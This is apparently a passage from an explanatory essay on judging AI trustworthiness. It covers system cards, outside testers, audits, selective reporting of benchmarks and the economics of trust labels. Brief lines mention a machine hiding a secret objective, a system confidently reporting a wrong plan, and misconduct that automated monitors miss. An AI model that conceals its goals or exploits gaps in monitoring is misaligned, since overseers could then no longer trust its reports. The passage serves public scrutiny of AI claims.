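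Those unfinished items include the ones that matter most for integrity. A vehicle that has misunderstood what its user wants can carry out the wrong plan competently and report high confidence in it. A machine with a secret objective, like Devitt's robot, would have no reason to report that objective. Self-assessment can therefore help an honest but limited machine warn its user, but it can't show that the machine is honest.

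### System cards and outside testers

Developers also make claims about a whole model in its system card, a document they publish with the model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests behind those claims. The card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes OpenAI's own measurements of misconduct and results from Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Readers can check less of such a card than its detail suggests. They can work through the arithmetic, and may find that a rate of zero rules out less than it seems to. They can test the released model on their own tasks, and other laboratories can repeat the public benchmarks. But nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the coding tasks it took from its staff's work, or find out how much misconduct its automatic monitor missed. The public model may also have safeguards that were off during a test, so an outsider who gets a different result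 can't be sure that the card was wrong.

Readers will find it even harder to tell what a model card leaves out. If a developer compares two equally well-behaved models on 20 noisy tests, the new model will come out ahead on about ten of them by chance. A card that reported only those ten could be entirely accurate and still give the impression of steady improvement. Readers could not detect the selection from the published numbers. It would be much easier to detect if the developer had given a list of planned tests to someone outside the company beforehand.

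Outside testers are valuable partly because they have less reason to make a model look good. The institute's results were much less favourable to Astra than most of OpenAI's own, which is some evidence that they didn't depend on OpenAI's approval. Apollo's warning that its testing period was short is useful for the same reason. A developer that publishes such findings deserves some credit, although outsiders can't see what it might have withheld.

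An audit could go further by examining records that the public never sees, such as internal incident reports and failed tests. Whether it does depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may look at, and whether the company can block the findings. A law can require an audit without specifying any of this. Even a strict audit may only confirm that a company followed its own procedures, and those procedures can miss the problem, as the official emissions test did with Volkswagen's cars.

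### Trust labels and machine washing

Most people will never read a system card or an audit, and a label such as "certified trustworthy AI" would be quicker to use. Critics suspect that labels will mostly help companies look responsible. *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) compares misleading claims about ethical AI with the environmental claims of companies that pollute as much as ever. A label can easily mislead users, because they judge it by the same quick rules they use to judge a website, and few will ask what a company had to do to get it.

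Labels can be made hard to earn. Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" trustworthiness cues, which cost a company something to display and so discourage fakes. They also cite proposals for independent certification, and Knowles and Richards's argument that the public distrusts AI because the institutions that would guarantee its trustworthiness are underdeveloped. If that argument is right, abolishing labels would leave the public with only advertising to judge by.

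An expensive label isn't necessarily informative, however. Suppose a label brings a company $5 million in extra profit and the audit fee is $1 million. A company with a sound program will apply, but so will a company with a flawed one if its chance of passing is greater than one in five, because a failed application costs only the fee. The audit deters companies with flawed programs only if it catches more than four in five of them. Raising the fee to $2 million lowers that requirement to three in five, but it also shuts out an honest small company for which the label is worth only $1.5 million. A large penalty for cheating would work better than a high fee, since an honest company would seldom have to pay it.

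The critics are therefore right about labels that companies award themselves and about audits that nearly everyone passes. Their objection is much weaker against a label from a body that publishes its tests, reports how many applicants fail, and withdraws the label when a program changes for the worse. Even such a label covers only one version of a program in one use. A hospital that sees it on the heart-scan program still has to find out whether the auditors tested the same version, on scans from machines like its own.
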